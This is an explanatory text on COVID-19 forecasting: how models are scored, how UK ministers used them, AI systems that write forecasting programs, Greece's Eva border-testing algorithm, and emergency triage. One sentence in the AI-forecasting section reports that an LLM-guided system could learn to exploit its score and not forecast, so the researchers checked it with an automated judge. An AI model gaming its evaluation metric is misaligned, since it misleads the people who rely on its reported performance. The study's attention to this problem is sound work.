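An early warning is a signal that something unusual may be happening. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many people will go into hospital next week. A scenario estimates what would happen under a particular assumption, such as how many people would need intensive care if schools closed next month.

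The UK's modellers regularly produced short-term projections, which fall between forecasts and scenarios. According to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the government's website, these extended current trends by a few weeks, assuming that neither policy nor behaviour would change. If 500 people a day are going into hospital and the number doubles every two weeks, the projection for two weeks ahead is 1,000 a day. A forecaster who expects the government to close pubs on Monday should give a lower number, provided the closure can reduce admissions by then. Both numbers can be sound, because only the forecast accounts for expected changes.

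Modellers produce these numbers in several ways. A mechanistic model represents how people infect each other. The simplest version tracks the number of people who can still catch the disease, S, and the number who are infected, I, in a population of N:

new infections per day = β × I × S/N

recoveries per day = γ × I

Here β is the number of people that one infected person would infect each day if nobody were immune, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. The reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, is (β/γ) × (S/N). Infections rise when it is above 1 and fall when it is below. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, the reproduction number starts at 2.5. A lockdown that cuts contacts by 70% lowers β to 0.15 and the reproduction number to 0.75, so infections fall. A modeller can test a policy by changing β, but the forecast depends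 on knowing how much the policy would affect β.

A statistical model extends patterns in the recorded numbers without representing how the disease spreads. A machine-learning model does the same with a more flexible formula and often more data, such as records of people's movements from their phones. It can be accurate while conditions resemble its training data, but it has no obvious way to represent a lockdown if that data includes none. Many models used in practice combine these approaches.

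Small errors grow quickly in epidemic forecasts because infections multiply. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated in hindsight that the British epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. Starting from 1,000 infections, the faster rate gives about 3,700 after one week and the slower rate about 3,200. After four weeks of unchecked growth, the figures are about 190,000 and 102,000.

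### New variants and changed behaviour

Dataset shift affects epidemic models at least as much as it affects hospital alarms. Suppose a model has learned that 1% of reported cases end in death about three weeks later. If a milder variant takes over, the model will predict too many deaths for a given number of cases. If the variant also spreads faster, the model will predict too few cases.

When the Omicron variant emerged in South Africa in November 2021, early data suggested that it was less severe. *Chapter 5* explains that nobody could tell whether this would hold in the UK, where the population was older and had a different history of infection and vaccination. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) found that frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions also made model forecasts less accurate.

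Feedback is a separate limit that would affect even a perfect model of the disease. A published forecast can change what people do, and so change the number it was meant to predict. Suppose 1,000 people will go into hospital next month if nobody reacts, and that for every 100 admissions forecast, people cut their contacts enough to prevent 25. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 750 admissions and looks too high. A forecast of 750 leads to about 810 and looks too low. Only a forecast of 800 comes true, because the reaction to it prevents 200 admissions.

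A forecaster who knew exactly how people would react could find that number, but in practice nobody knows this. Ferguson told the UK Inquiry that very few models try to predict changes in behaviour, because researchers don't understand those changes well enough to put numbers on them. A less accurate forecast can also be more useful. In the example, the forecast of 1,000 was wrong by 250 but kept 50 more people out of hospital than the accurate forecast did. Exaggerating forecasts for this reason is dangerous, though, because people who notice will stop reacting.

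### How the American forecasts scored

The largest test of epidemic forecasting took place in the United States, where the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts every week in a standard format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. It compared 28 models from universities, companies, government laboratories and individuals.

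The teams submitted their forecasts before the deaths happened, so they could not adjust their models to fit the answer. To show how sure they were, they gave 23 numbers for each forecast, made up of a central estimate and the lower and upper limits of 11 ranges, from narrow to wide. A 50% range should contain the true figure half the time and a 95% range 95% of the time.

The interval score measures how good a forecast range is, and a lower score is better. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the true figure falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the nearest edge multiplied by 2/α, where α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster accepted. The multiplier is 4 for a 50% range (α = 0.5) and 40 for a 95% range (α = 0.05), so a miss by the same distance adds ten times the penalty when the forecaster claimed 95% confidence instead of 50%.

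Cramer and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 50% range of 40 to 60 deaths when 30 people die. The range is 20 wide and misses the actual number by 10, so the score is 20 + 4 × 10, or 60. The table compares that forecast with a more cautious one.

| Actual deaths | Score for a range of 40 to 60 | Score for a range of 20 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 140 | 100 |

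A narrow range scores better than a wide one if it contains the actual outcome and worse if it misses by a lot, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores for all 11 ranges with the error of the central estimate.

The Hub's baseline repeated the latest week's deaths, with a range based on how much the numbers had changed in the past. Eighteen of the 28 models had less error than the baseline. The best was the ensemble, the Hub's combined forecast, with 39% less error. The next best were two single models, a mechanistic one from the University of Massachusetts with 37% less error and one by the physicist Dean Karlen with 36%. A neural-network model from Georgia Tech had 25% less error. Neither machine learning nor extra data guaranteed a good result, and three of the seven best single models used only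 the standard counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths.

For each of the 23 numbers, the ensemble used the average of all the teams' submissions until July 2020 and the median after that. The median is less affected by a single extreme forecast. If three models predict 80, 100 and 300 deaths and 110 people die, the average of 160 is off by 50, while the median of 100 is off by 10.

Averaged over the whole period, the ensemble was only slightly better than the best single model. Its main advantage was that it didn't require picking that model in advance, which nobody could have done reliably. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) notes that the models' relative performance was somewhat unstable over time, so giving more weight to models that had recently done well was risky. The ensemble produced the single best forecast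 less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020. It found that combined forecasts did well but did not clearly beat the individual models.

Most American teams were overconfident in their forecasts. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true number of deaths 90% of the time, but three models' ranges did so less than 35% of the time. A health official who planned for the worst case in one of those models would have prepared for too few deaths in most weeks.

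Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they went. Error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. But the baseline got worse even faster. At one week, 11 models beat it on average, and at four weeks 19 did. The models therefore improved on the baseline more at four weeks than at one, even though their forecasts were less accurate.

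The models did worst when officials most needed them, generally predicting too few deaths as deaths rose and too many as they fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true figure less than 80% of the time. New cases were harder to predict than deaths, which follow infections by weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts and found that the 95% ranges contained the true figure less than half the time as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew.

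### Whether forecasting failed

John Ioannidis and colleagues argued early in the pandemic that forecasting had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, a study of ambulance services, quotes their list of causes, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency, and "group-think and bandwagon effects". Vikram Patel of Harvard similarly wrote that estimates of "mountains of dead bodies" had fuelled panic and that the early models all rested on huge assumptions that went unacknowledged.

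*MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC*, a comparative study by modellers, argued in response to Patel that most good models did try to state their assumptions, and that the highest death tolls were explicitly calculated for an epidemic in which nobody intervened. A dire prediction can also change people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

This defence is correct, but if it is applied to every prediction that proves too high, no overestimate can count against the model. Critics can instead compare what happened with the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the policies governments adopted, rather than with the worst one. They can also check forecasts over a period too short for behaviour to matter much. Most people who die in a given week caught the virus weeks earlier, so people's reactions to a forecast can't explain why it was badly wrong about the next week's deaths.

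The Hub's ensemble passed that short-term test. But the Hub began in April 2020, after the forecasts that drew the strongest criticism, so its record does not show that those forecasts were sound.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, a later critique of the Hub's models, found that about two-thirds of them failed to beat the assumption that case numbers would stay the same, and one-third failed to beat a straight trend line. It found that no type of model, including ensembles, was better than the others, and warned that appearing on official websites made poor models seem authoritative. Its results conflict with *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting*, which found that ensembles forecast cases better than other approaches. The conflict may be partly due to the critique's use of average percentage error, which ignores the range around a forecast. This measure also penalizes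 overestimates more, because the error is capped at 100% for forecasts that are too low but has no limit for those that are too high.

Neither side's statistics can determine how cautious a government should be. In *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, published in March 2020, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) made a simple forecast that assumed the past pattern would continue. They pointed out that underestimating a pandemic and doing too little is much worse than being too careful. Hospital wards set low alarm thresholds for the same reason. The asymmetry gives a minister reason to act on the upper end of a forecast's range, but it doesn't justify the forecaster moving the range upwards.

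### People against models

Groups of people also made numerical forecasts during the pandemic. Two early studies, including *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022), found that combined human forecasts performed about as well as combined models, at least for cases.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes a follow-up that ran from 24 May to 16 August 2021. Each week, volunteers predicted cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Some entered their predictions directly, while others predicted the reproduction number, which software used to calculate cases and deaths. The researchers sent the median of all the forecasts to the European version of the Forecast Hub.

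The crowd forecast both cases and deaths about as well as the Hub's official ensemble, although the result depended on how the researchers scored it. When people predicted the reproduction number and a simulation calculated the resulting cases and deaths, the forecasts were as good as direct predictions for cases but worse for deaths.

The comparison did not fully separate human judgement from modelling, because the volunteers could look up published model forecasts before making their own, and the modelling teams had used judgement to choose assumptions. The results suggest that in 2021 the available data limited accuracy more than the method did. They also mean that a country without a modelling team could have got a reasonable short-term forecast by asking a few dozen interested people. However, it would have had to ask them again every week for every region, whereas models can produce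 forecasts for thousands of places at once.

### What British ministers did with the models

The UK has the most detailed official account of how a government used such models. University groups ran them, and a committee called SPI-M-O compared the results and passed a consensus to SAGE, which advised ministers. From around May 2020, the committee combined at least three models, and often more than ten, to estimate the reproduction number. The estimate reflected infections from two to three weeks earlier.

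Medley estimated that waiting for agreement caused a delay of two days at most. Ferguson, however, pointed out that on 11 February 2020 his group had published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die, and that SPI-M-O did not report one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. The committee had wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report on the government's decisions, Hallett (2025) accepted Medley's figure and judged the delay worthwhile.

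The models were most useful for general conclusions. Before England lifted its third lockdown in spring 2021, scenarios showed that vaccination alone would almost certainly not stop the virus from spreading, and that a large wave was likely when restrictions ended. The outcome also depended on how well the vaccines worked and how people would behave, which nobody could yet know. The modellers therefore recommended lifting restrictions according to the data rather than on fixed dates. *Chapter 5* says that each of these findings proved correct.

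Ministers often misread scenarios as forecasts. In autumn 2020 the UK government cited draft worst-case scenarios when it publicly argued for a second lockdown. These scenarios described the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, so they did not predict what would happen under the lockdown. When the actual numbers were lower, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting their predictions wrong. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had written in his diary in July that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

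The modellers also misjudged what politicians would accept. John Edmunds, one of the leading modellers, told the Inquiry that his committee was slow to model a lockdown in detail in early March 2020 because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. This was part of the reason ministers lacked an analysis of a lockdown when they were about to order one. The Treasury never produced an overall estimate of the cost of a lockdown or of avoiding one.

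Better forecasts would not have guaranteed a timely response. By autumn 2020, SPI-M-O's projections showed that hospital admissions in England could reach or exceed spring levels if nothing changed. Hallett found that governments had ample warning of the second wave and again failed to act in time. She also criticised ministers for repeatedly saying they were "following the science", a phrase they used at 15 of 30 press conferences in the first month. The phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions.

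The Inquiry's own summary said that modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the certainty of the result. The summary also wrongly attributed the whole reduction to moving the compulsory lockdown forward by a week. Ferguson confirmed that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week as well. The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding about the timing of the lockdown rested on all the evidence.

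### AI systems that write the forecasting models

In September 2025, Google researchers reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that their software had beaten the Forecast Hub's ensemble. The system uses a language model to write a forecasting program, then runs it on past data and scores it. It then has the model revise the most promising programs, and repeats the process along many branches. Its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the ensemble.

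The researchers also counted 14 separate strategies that beat the ensemble, ten of which combined existing ones. But that comparison covered only three weekly forecasting dates, and all the tests used past data.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) showed how much it mattered that Google's system had corrected hospital figures, while the Hub's teams had worked with the original ones. Hospitals report late and correct their figures. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for the latest week and later raises the figure to 100. A team forecasting at the time starts from 60 and predicts too few admissions for the following week, whereas a model tested a year later starts from 100.

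Bracher and Funk sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest figure was later revised. Where the revision was 1% or less, Google's system and the ensemble performed equally well. Where it was more than 25%, Google's system had 31% less error. Nine cases accounted for 20% of its total advantage. Bracher and Funk concluded that virtually all of the reported 11% gain came from leakage, the use of information that was not available at the time. They were still impressed that the system matched the ensemble.

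Martinson, Brenner and colleagues submitted forecasts for COVID-19, flu and RSV, another common respiratory virus, to the US CDC hubs in real time during the 2025–26 season. They reported the results in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026). The group included Nicholas Reich, whose laboratory had helped to set up the original Hub. Their system wrote a variety of models and combined them, and the combination consistently matched or beat the hubs' own ensembles. Bracher and Funk acknowledged that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. They also noted that Google had substantially changed the method since the first study, using an ensemble instead of choosing a single best model, and that relative performance can vary a lot over time.

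In one full season, forecasts from AI-written models were at least as good as the combined work of expert teams. This is strong evidence that such forecasting doesn't need a specialist to build each model. People still chose what to forecast and how to score it. Martinson and colleagues found that the choice of measure affected whether the system learned to forecast or to exploit the score, and they used an automated judge to check that a program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to.

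Other researchers use language models to make the forecasts directly. PandemicLLM, from Johns Hopkins University, turns information such as public health policies, case trends and data on circulating variants into text. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes it as a language model trained further to sort the trend in hospital admissions into ordered categories, one week and three weeks ahead. This could help with new variants, because a report about a variant may appear before the variant affects case or hospital numbers. HospiMedica's *New AI Tool Accurately Predicts Spread of Infectious Disease* (2025) reported that it significantly outperformed existing methods. But the test used past periods of the pandemic, where leakage is hard to rule out, partly because a language model's training text may include accounts of the wave it is asked to predict.

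In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a language model under conditions closer to real use. They trained it on an early period, then gave it weekly COVID-19 data in order through five periods dominated by different variants. The model stayed fixed, but the system around it recorded how each forecast turned out and used those records in later forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models. Google's system does not need this ability, because its language model writes the specialised model and the program does the arithmetic.

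Health agencies can forecast in real time without language models. As part of a national winter programme, Plank, Young and colleagues ran two models every week from May to October 2025 on live data for COVID-19, flu and RSV (*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, 2026).

Early warning has developed more slowly. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) combined Google searches with official data to predict when outbreaks would begin, because American surveillance lags by one to two weeks. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that weighs written evidence and chooses among forecasting models. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four and detected the rise before the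 official outbreak notice. The case study covers only one outbreak, which the developers already knew had happened. BlueDot was also tested on past outbreaks, and neither test shows how many false alarms a health agency should expect in a year.

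## Letting an algorithm choose whom to test: the Greek border

Ministers who received epidemic forecasts still had to decide how to respond. In the summer of 2020, the Greek government let software make one narrow decision: which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. This is one of the strongest cases from the pandemic for handing a decision to software.

Greece reopened its borders to visitors on 1 July 2020. Tourism supports close to a fifth of Greek jobs, according to USC Marshall's *A Data-Driven Reopening* (2020), but the country's laboratories could test only a fraction of arrivals. Most European countries sorted travellers by country of origin, using published figures on cases, deaths and positive tests. Travellers from white-listed countries could enter freely, those from grey-listed countries needed a negative PCR test before travelling, those from red-listed countries had to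 quarantine, and those from black-listed countries were barred. Greece first planned to add random tests at the border.

Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek data scientist at the University of Southern California, emailed Greece's prime minister to offer advice and got a reply within hours, according to a *Nature* editorial excerpted in The Living Library's *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021). He and his colleagues built a system nicknamed Eva, which ran at all 40 of the country's points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva worked and estimates how well it did.

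### From the form to the swab

One member of each household filled in a passenger locator form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving their country and region, age group, gender, and point and date of entry. At the peak of the season about 42,000 forms came in each day, and Greece could test about one arriving household in six. Eva allocated the day's tests and sent each traveller a QR code. Border staff scanned it and either swabbed the traveller or let them through. Anyone they swabbed had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours until the result came back.

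Eva used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, observes the results and adjusts what it does next. It first sorted travellers into types. In a typical fortnight, the forms covered about 170 countries and 17,000 regions. With ten age groups and three gender options, that made more than 500,000 possible combinations, too many to estimate separately, so each country began as a single type. Once a week, the program ran a LASSO regression, which predicts test results from all the traveller's details but penalises every weight, which shrinks most of them to exactly zero. A weight that stayed above zero marked a group riskier than its country's average. If Madrid had one, the program split "Spain" into "Madrid" and "the rest of Spain".

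Eva gave no weight to age or gender all summer, probably because the form recorded only one member of each household, and the other members differed in both. In practice, it sorted people only by where they came from.

The next step was to estimate the prevalence in each type. The obvious estimate is the share of its travellers who recently tested positive, but only about 2 travellers in 1,000 did. If one of 50 people from a small country tests positive, the observed share is 20 per 1,000, ten times the typical rate, on the strength of one swab. Bastani and colleagues found that these raw shares had larger errors than assuming that nobody from any country was infected. They used a method called empirical Bayes instead, which pulls each type's estimate towards an average:

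estimate = S/(S + n) × average prevalence + n/(S + n) × observed share

Here n is the number of tests on that type in the last 14 days of results, and the average covers types from countries with the same colour designation. S is the weight given to that average, measured in tests. The method is "empirical" because the program calculates both the average and S from the test results, whereas a traditional Bayesian would ask experts for them.

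Suppose the average is 2 per 1,000 and S is 300. The small country with one positive in 50 gets an estimate of about 4.6 per 1,000. A large country with 60 positives in 3,000 tests has the same observed share, but its estimate is 18.4 per 1,000 because many more tests support that share.

### Why not test the riskiest group every time

Given these estimates, a greedy program would give every test to the traveller types with the highest prevalence. That finds the most infections today if the estimates are right, but it produces no new results for the other types. For example, if types A, B and C each send 1,000 travellers a day, there are 1,000 tests, and A has the highest estimated prevalence, all the tests would go to A.

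| Type | Infected per 1,000 | Tests, greedy policy | Tests, mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1,000 | 800 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Infections found per day | | 6 | 5.4 |

The mixed policy looks slightly wasteful until an outbreak raises the prevalence in B from 4 to 20 per 1,000. The greedy program keeps testing A, finds 6 infections a day and lets 22 infected people through. Its estimate for B doesn't change because nobody is testing travellers from B, and once the old results expire, the estimate is based only on an average of other types.

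The mixed policy finds 7 infections a day from the start of the outbreak. After five days it has found about ten infected people among 500 travellers from B, instead of the expected two. If it then moves 800 tests to B and leaves 100 each for A and C, it finds 16.8 a day. In quiet times, the policy finds 0.6 fewer infections a day than it would without the spare tests, or 18 fewer over a month, but two days at the higher outbreak rate make up for that.

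Testing the types that look riskiest now is called exploitation, and testing to improve the estimates is called exploration. Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. To balance the two, Eva gave each type an index that combined its estimated prevalence with the uncertainty of that estimate. If two types had the same estimate, the one with fewer tests had the higher index. Eva assigned a test to the type with the highest index, recalculated, and repeated until the tests ran out.

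Laboratory results took up to two days, so an uncertain type would have kept its high index all day and taken thousands of tests. Eva therefore updated its records as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already come back. For a type with an estimated prevalence of 4 per 1,000, it added 0.004 of a positive and 0.996 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the next test could go elsewhere. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues replayed 1 September 2020 without this step. The program would have tested more than half the travellers from a country with a prevalence of 0.54 per 1,000 and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the step, it tested nearly all of the riskier group.

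For most of the season, about 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers whom a greedy program would have passed over. Most of these travellers were from medium-risk types, so the average estimated prevalence among the people tested was only about 20% lower than under the greedy policy. Some Greek officials at first thought these tests wasteful. The designers persuaded them with a chart of each type's estimate and margin of error, which showed that a type with a low estimate could still be dangerous if its margin was wide.

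### How many more infections it found

Greece had no second border where it could try random testing, so Bastani and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate how many infections another policy would have found. For each type of traveller, this method multiplies the number of infections Eva found by the chance of being tested under the other policy, then divides by the chance of being tested under Eva.

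Suppose Eva tests 8,000 of 10,000 travellers from a risky type and finds 80 infections, and tests 2,000 of 40,000 from a safer type and finds 4. Random testing with the same 10,000 tests would cover 20% of all travellers. It would find 80 × 0.2/0.8 = 20 infections in the risky type and 4 × 0.2/0.05 = 16 in the safer one, for a total of 36, compared with Eva's 84. This estimate works because Eva chose travellers at random within each type, so those it tested represent those it didn't. The researchers excluded the further 0.6% of arrivals whom border agents tested at their own discretion.

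The table gives the number of infections Eva found for each one that another policy would have found with the same tests.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Testing in proportion to a country's cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Testing in proportion to its deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Testing in proportion to its share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

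At the peak, random testing would have needed 85% more tests to find as many infected travellers as Eva. The advantage shrank in October because fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. Choosing whom to test matters less as a country tests more of its arrivals, and not at all if it can test everyone. In October, Eva's lead over the three policies based on published figures was small enough to be due to chance.

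Some accounts exaggerate the study's results. The *Nature* editorial gave the result for the peak season as two to four times, but that range covers only the best parts of that season. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research that gave the work an award, wrote that Eva had effectively doubled Greece's testing capacity at the border.

Even by the accurate figures, many infected people entered the country undetected. Random tests on 18% of arrivals would find roughly 18% of the infected travellers, so Eva, which found 1.85 times as many, caught about a third. The designers acknowledged in their July 2020 announcement that no screening finds every infected visitor, and they relied on Greece's contact tracers to catch some of the rest.

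These are modelled comparisons by the people who built the system, not results from a randomised trial, and the editorial pointed to the need for independent verification. The researchers did make some choices that favoured the rival policies, giving them cleaned-up statistics that nobody had at the time and the same grey list that Greece had drawn up with Eva's help. But they tested only one simple way of using published figures, and a more sophisticated one might have come closer to Eva's performance.

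They tried to rule that out by training models to predict from published figures which countries had more than 0.5% of their travellers infected. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing, and 0.62 when the model could also learn a separate adjustment for each country. Published figures often lagged by about nine days. They also described people ill enough to get tested, who could differ from travellers. German visitors, for example, were younger than Germans in general. The result is slightly weaker evidence against published figures than it looks, because the test treated Eva's own estimates as the true prevalence, and errors in those estimates would lower the score of even a good predictor.

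Whether finding more infections at the border made Greeks safer is much less certain. Drakopoulos told USC Today (2021), "I believe we saved lives", but the study did not measure illness or deaths inside Greece. Bogogiannidou, Koureas and colleagues (2023), in *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, tested leftover blood samples for antibodies. In December 2020 they found antibodies in 2.58% of people on Crete, which had received about half of that year's tourists, and in 10.75% on the mainland. But the rates had been almost equal in October, when the season was ending, so the gap opened after most tourists had left. The researchers, one of whom also worked on Eva, list sunshine, outdoor holidays and tourists who kept to themselves as other explanations. *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece*, which traced virus genomes, found that few infections came from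 abroad even after the borders opened. That is consistent with effective border controls, but random testing might also have kept the number low.

### The decision that officials kept

Eva allocated tests without anyone approving the list, but the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided which countries to grey-list, and they chose ten. Eva's estimates identified candidates for grey-listing, and a prevalence above 0.5% usually started a discussion.

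Bastani and colleagues estimate that a week after grey-listing, arrivals from a country were 39% lower than they would have been and prevalence among those who still came was 44% lower. By these estimates, about two-thirds fewer infected people arrived. In theory, a cut-off could determine when that reduction justifies losing so many visitors, but the designers found it hard to get officials to state their preferences precisely enough to set one, and the officials wanted room to consider other factors.

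This is the same difficulty as choosing an alarm threshold on a hospital ward, and it supports the view that making a prediction is different from making a decision. It doesn't show that the officials decided well, because nobody compared their choices with those a fixed cut-off would have made. Flexibility also lets a government avoid saying how many infections it would accept for a tourist season. Eva's information did let officials act earlier. The researchers estimate that this kept out extra infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva found at the border, assuming that without Eva officials would have listed the same countries nine days later.

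People also set the limits Eva worked within. The government fixed the number of tests at each point of entry and allowed only one form per household. The national expert committee let laboratories pool samples in groups of five but no larger, and it rejected rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy. The designers met officials twice a week.

Those meetings affected which model the designers chose. They tried a gradient boosted machine, a popular and accurate kind of prediction model that is hard to interpret, on two weeks of border data. When they added one invented positive case from one country, the estimates for other countries changed by anywhere from an 81% fall to a 504% rise. The country whose estimate fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough to put its travel rules up for discussion. An official could not have defended a decision that depended on one positive test from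 another country, so the designers chose the simpler formula.

### Profiling and privacy

Eva treated people differently according to where they came from, and most of the people it selected for testing were healthy. An interviewer for WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022) asked Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, how to stop such a system from reinforcing discrimination at borders. She replied that officials also have biases about which groups are risky, and that an algorithm checked against test results could reduce those biases.

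Her reply is sound but incomplete. Eva estimated the share of positive tests, not their number, so testing a group more heavily did not by itself make the group look riskier. Travellers within a type were chosen at random, so agents could not pick people on a hunch about a face or a surname. The lists that other countries used also sorted people by origin, and a red list could confine a whole country's travellers to quarantine, whereas a traveller tested under Eva lost a day or two. Still, an accurate estimate for a group doesn't resolve a traveller's objection to being treated as a member of one. Travellers from rarely tested countries had a further reason to object, because their estimates relied heavily on other countries' results.

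The designers consulted lawyers, epidemiologists and officials about privacy before deciding what the form could ask. They left out occupation because they considered it too invasive, though it might have helped predict infection. In hindsight, Eva could also have worked without age and gender. The government held the personal data, and the researchers never had access to it.

Travellers knew less about how the system worked than ministers did. Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a report for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, noted that the government's website did not make clear how a traveller's country of residence and recent trips affected the risk assessment. The website did promise that the data would be destroyed 23 days after entry. The designers later published their code, which is more useful to researchers than to travellers. According to the EDPB's *Hellenic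 SA*, Greece's data protection authority found breaches of privacy law in a government system separate from Eva, used for declaring home test results. That ruling is a reason to want outside audits as well as official assurances.

### When a decision can be handed over

Delegating the choice of whom to test was workable partly because of the narrow aim, which was to find as many infected travellers as possible with a fixed number of tests. The government had already set that number, so Eva only had to rank travellers, and nobody had to decide how many negative tests were acceptable for each infection found.

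The algorithm got feedback within two days, when a swab showed whether the traveller was infected, and that result did not depend on what anyone did next. On a hospital ward, staff who act on an alarm may never learn whether the patient would have got worse if they had not acted.

Each error also did fairly little harm. A needless test meant a day or two of isolation for a healthy person. A missed infection was more serious, since one traveller can start an outbreak, but Greece was already missing most infected arrivals and had contact tracers inside the country. Officials and designers met twice a week, so they could notice a problem and change the budget or the code within days. Eva displaced very little human judgement, because nobody could have studied 42,000 forms overnight and the alternative was mostly random selection.

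Greece is a single case and can't show which of these features were essential. Lockdowns make a useful comparison because they lack nearly all of them. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews 13 studies in which a program learned when to impose measures such as school closures and limits on movement. The programs generally did better than fixed rules or the policies governments had followed, with fewer infections or deaths or shorter lockdowns. But the epidemics were simulated, and the review calls for tests on real ones before the programs are used.

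Eleven of the 13 studies had the program balance the severity of the epidemic against the social or economic harm from restrictions, using weights that someone has to choose. Suppose a month's lockdown would prevent 2,000 deaths and cost €5 billion, or €2.5 million for each death prevented. The program would impose the lockdown if it were set to value a prevented death at €3 million, but not at €2 million. The programmer who sets that value makes the political decision that the program carries out.

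Feedback is also poor. The effect on deaths takes weeks to appear, and each country follows only one policy, so nobody can observe what another would have done. A simulator can estimate that only by assuming how people will behave, which epidemic modellers say they cannot predict well. The hardest problem is exploration. Eva learned by testing some travellers who were probably healthy. A program that learned about lockdowns in the same way would have to close some towns' schools partly to see what happened.

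Smaller decisions within an epidemic response can still resemble choosing whom to test at the border. Greece's civil protection ministry combined Eva's estimates with travellers' destinations to see which areas faced the most risk from arrivals, and sent mobile testing teams there. Because the number of teams was fixed and results came back within days, software could probably have chosen the towns too.

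## Rationing ventilators, vaccines and protection

Rationing ventilators was harder than testing at the Greek border, where officials agreed on what the tests should achieve and a single mistake usually did limited harm. When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in spring 2020, people disagreed about which patients to save, and a patient who needed a ventilator and didn't get one would probably die.

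Hospitals use the word triage for two tasks. In an ordinary emergency department, staff sort patients by urgency. A man with chest pain goes ahead of a woman with a sprained ankle, but she still gets treated that evening. When a resource is too scarce for everyone who needs it, staff have to choose who goes without. An accurate prediction of who will get worse is most of what staff need to sort patients by urgency. To choose who goes without, they also need a rule about which outcomes matter most, and patient data cannot supply one.

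### Sorting by urgency in Germany

*Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* (Bartenschlager, Grieger and colleagues, 2023) compared machine learning with a human-made algorithm for judging urgency, a decision tree that Germany's emergency medicine society suggested as a guideline. Staff using the tree check a patient's symptoms and vital signs, then the overall clinical picture, then blood tests and scans, and assign the patient to home, an ordinary ward or intensive care. The researchers applied it to the records of 3,543 COVID-19 patients, mostly from German hospitals, from March 2020 to January 2021. They counted a destination as correct if it matched the highest level of care the patient eventually received.

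The decision tree was right for 27% of patients. An extended version, which added points for abnormal results, was right for about 51%, and machine learning for up to 78%. A combination of machine learning and a readable decision tree was right for about 73% and was best at finding patients who would need intensive care, identifying 72% of them.

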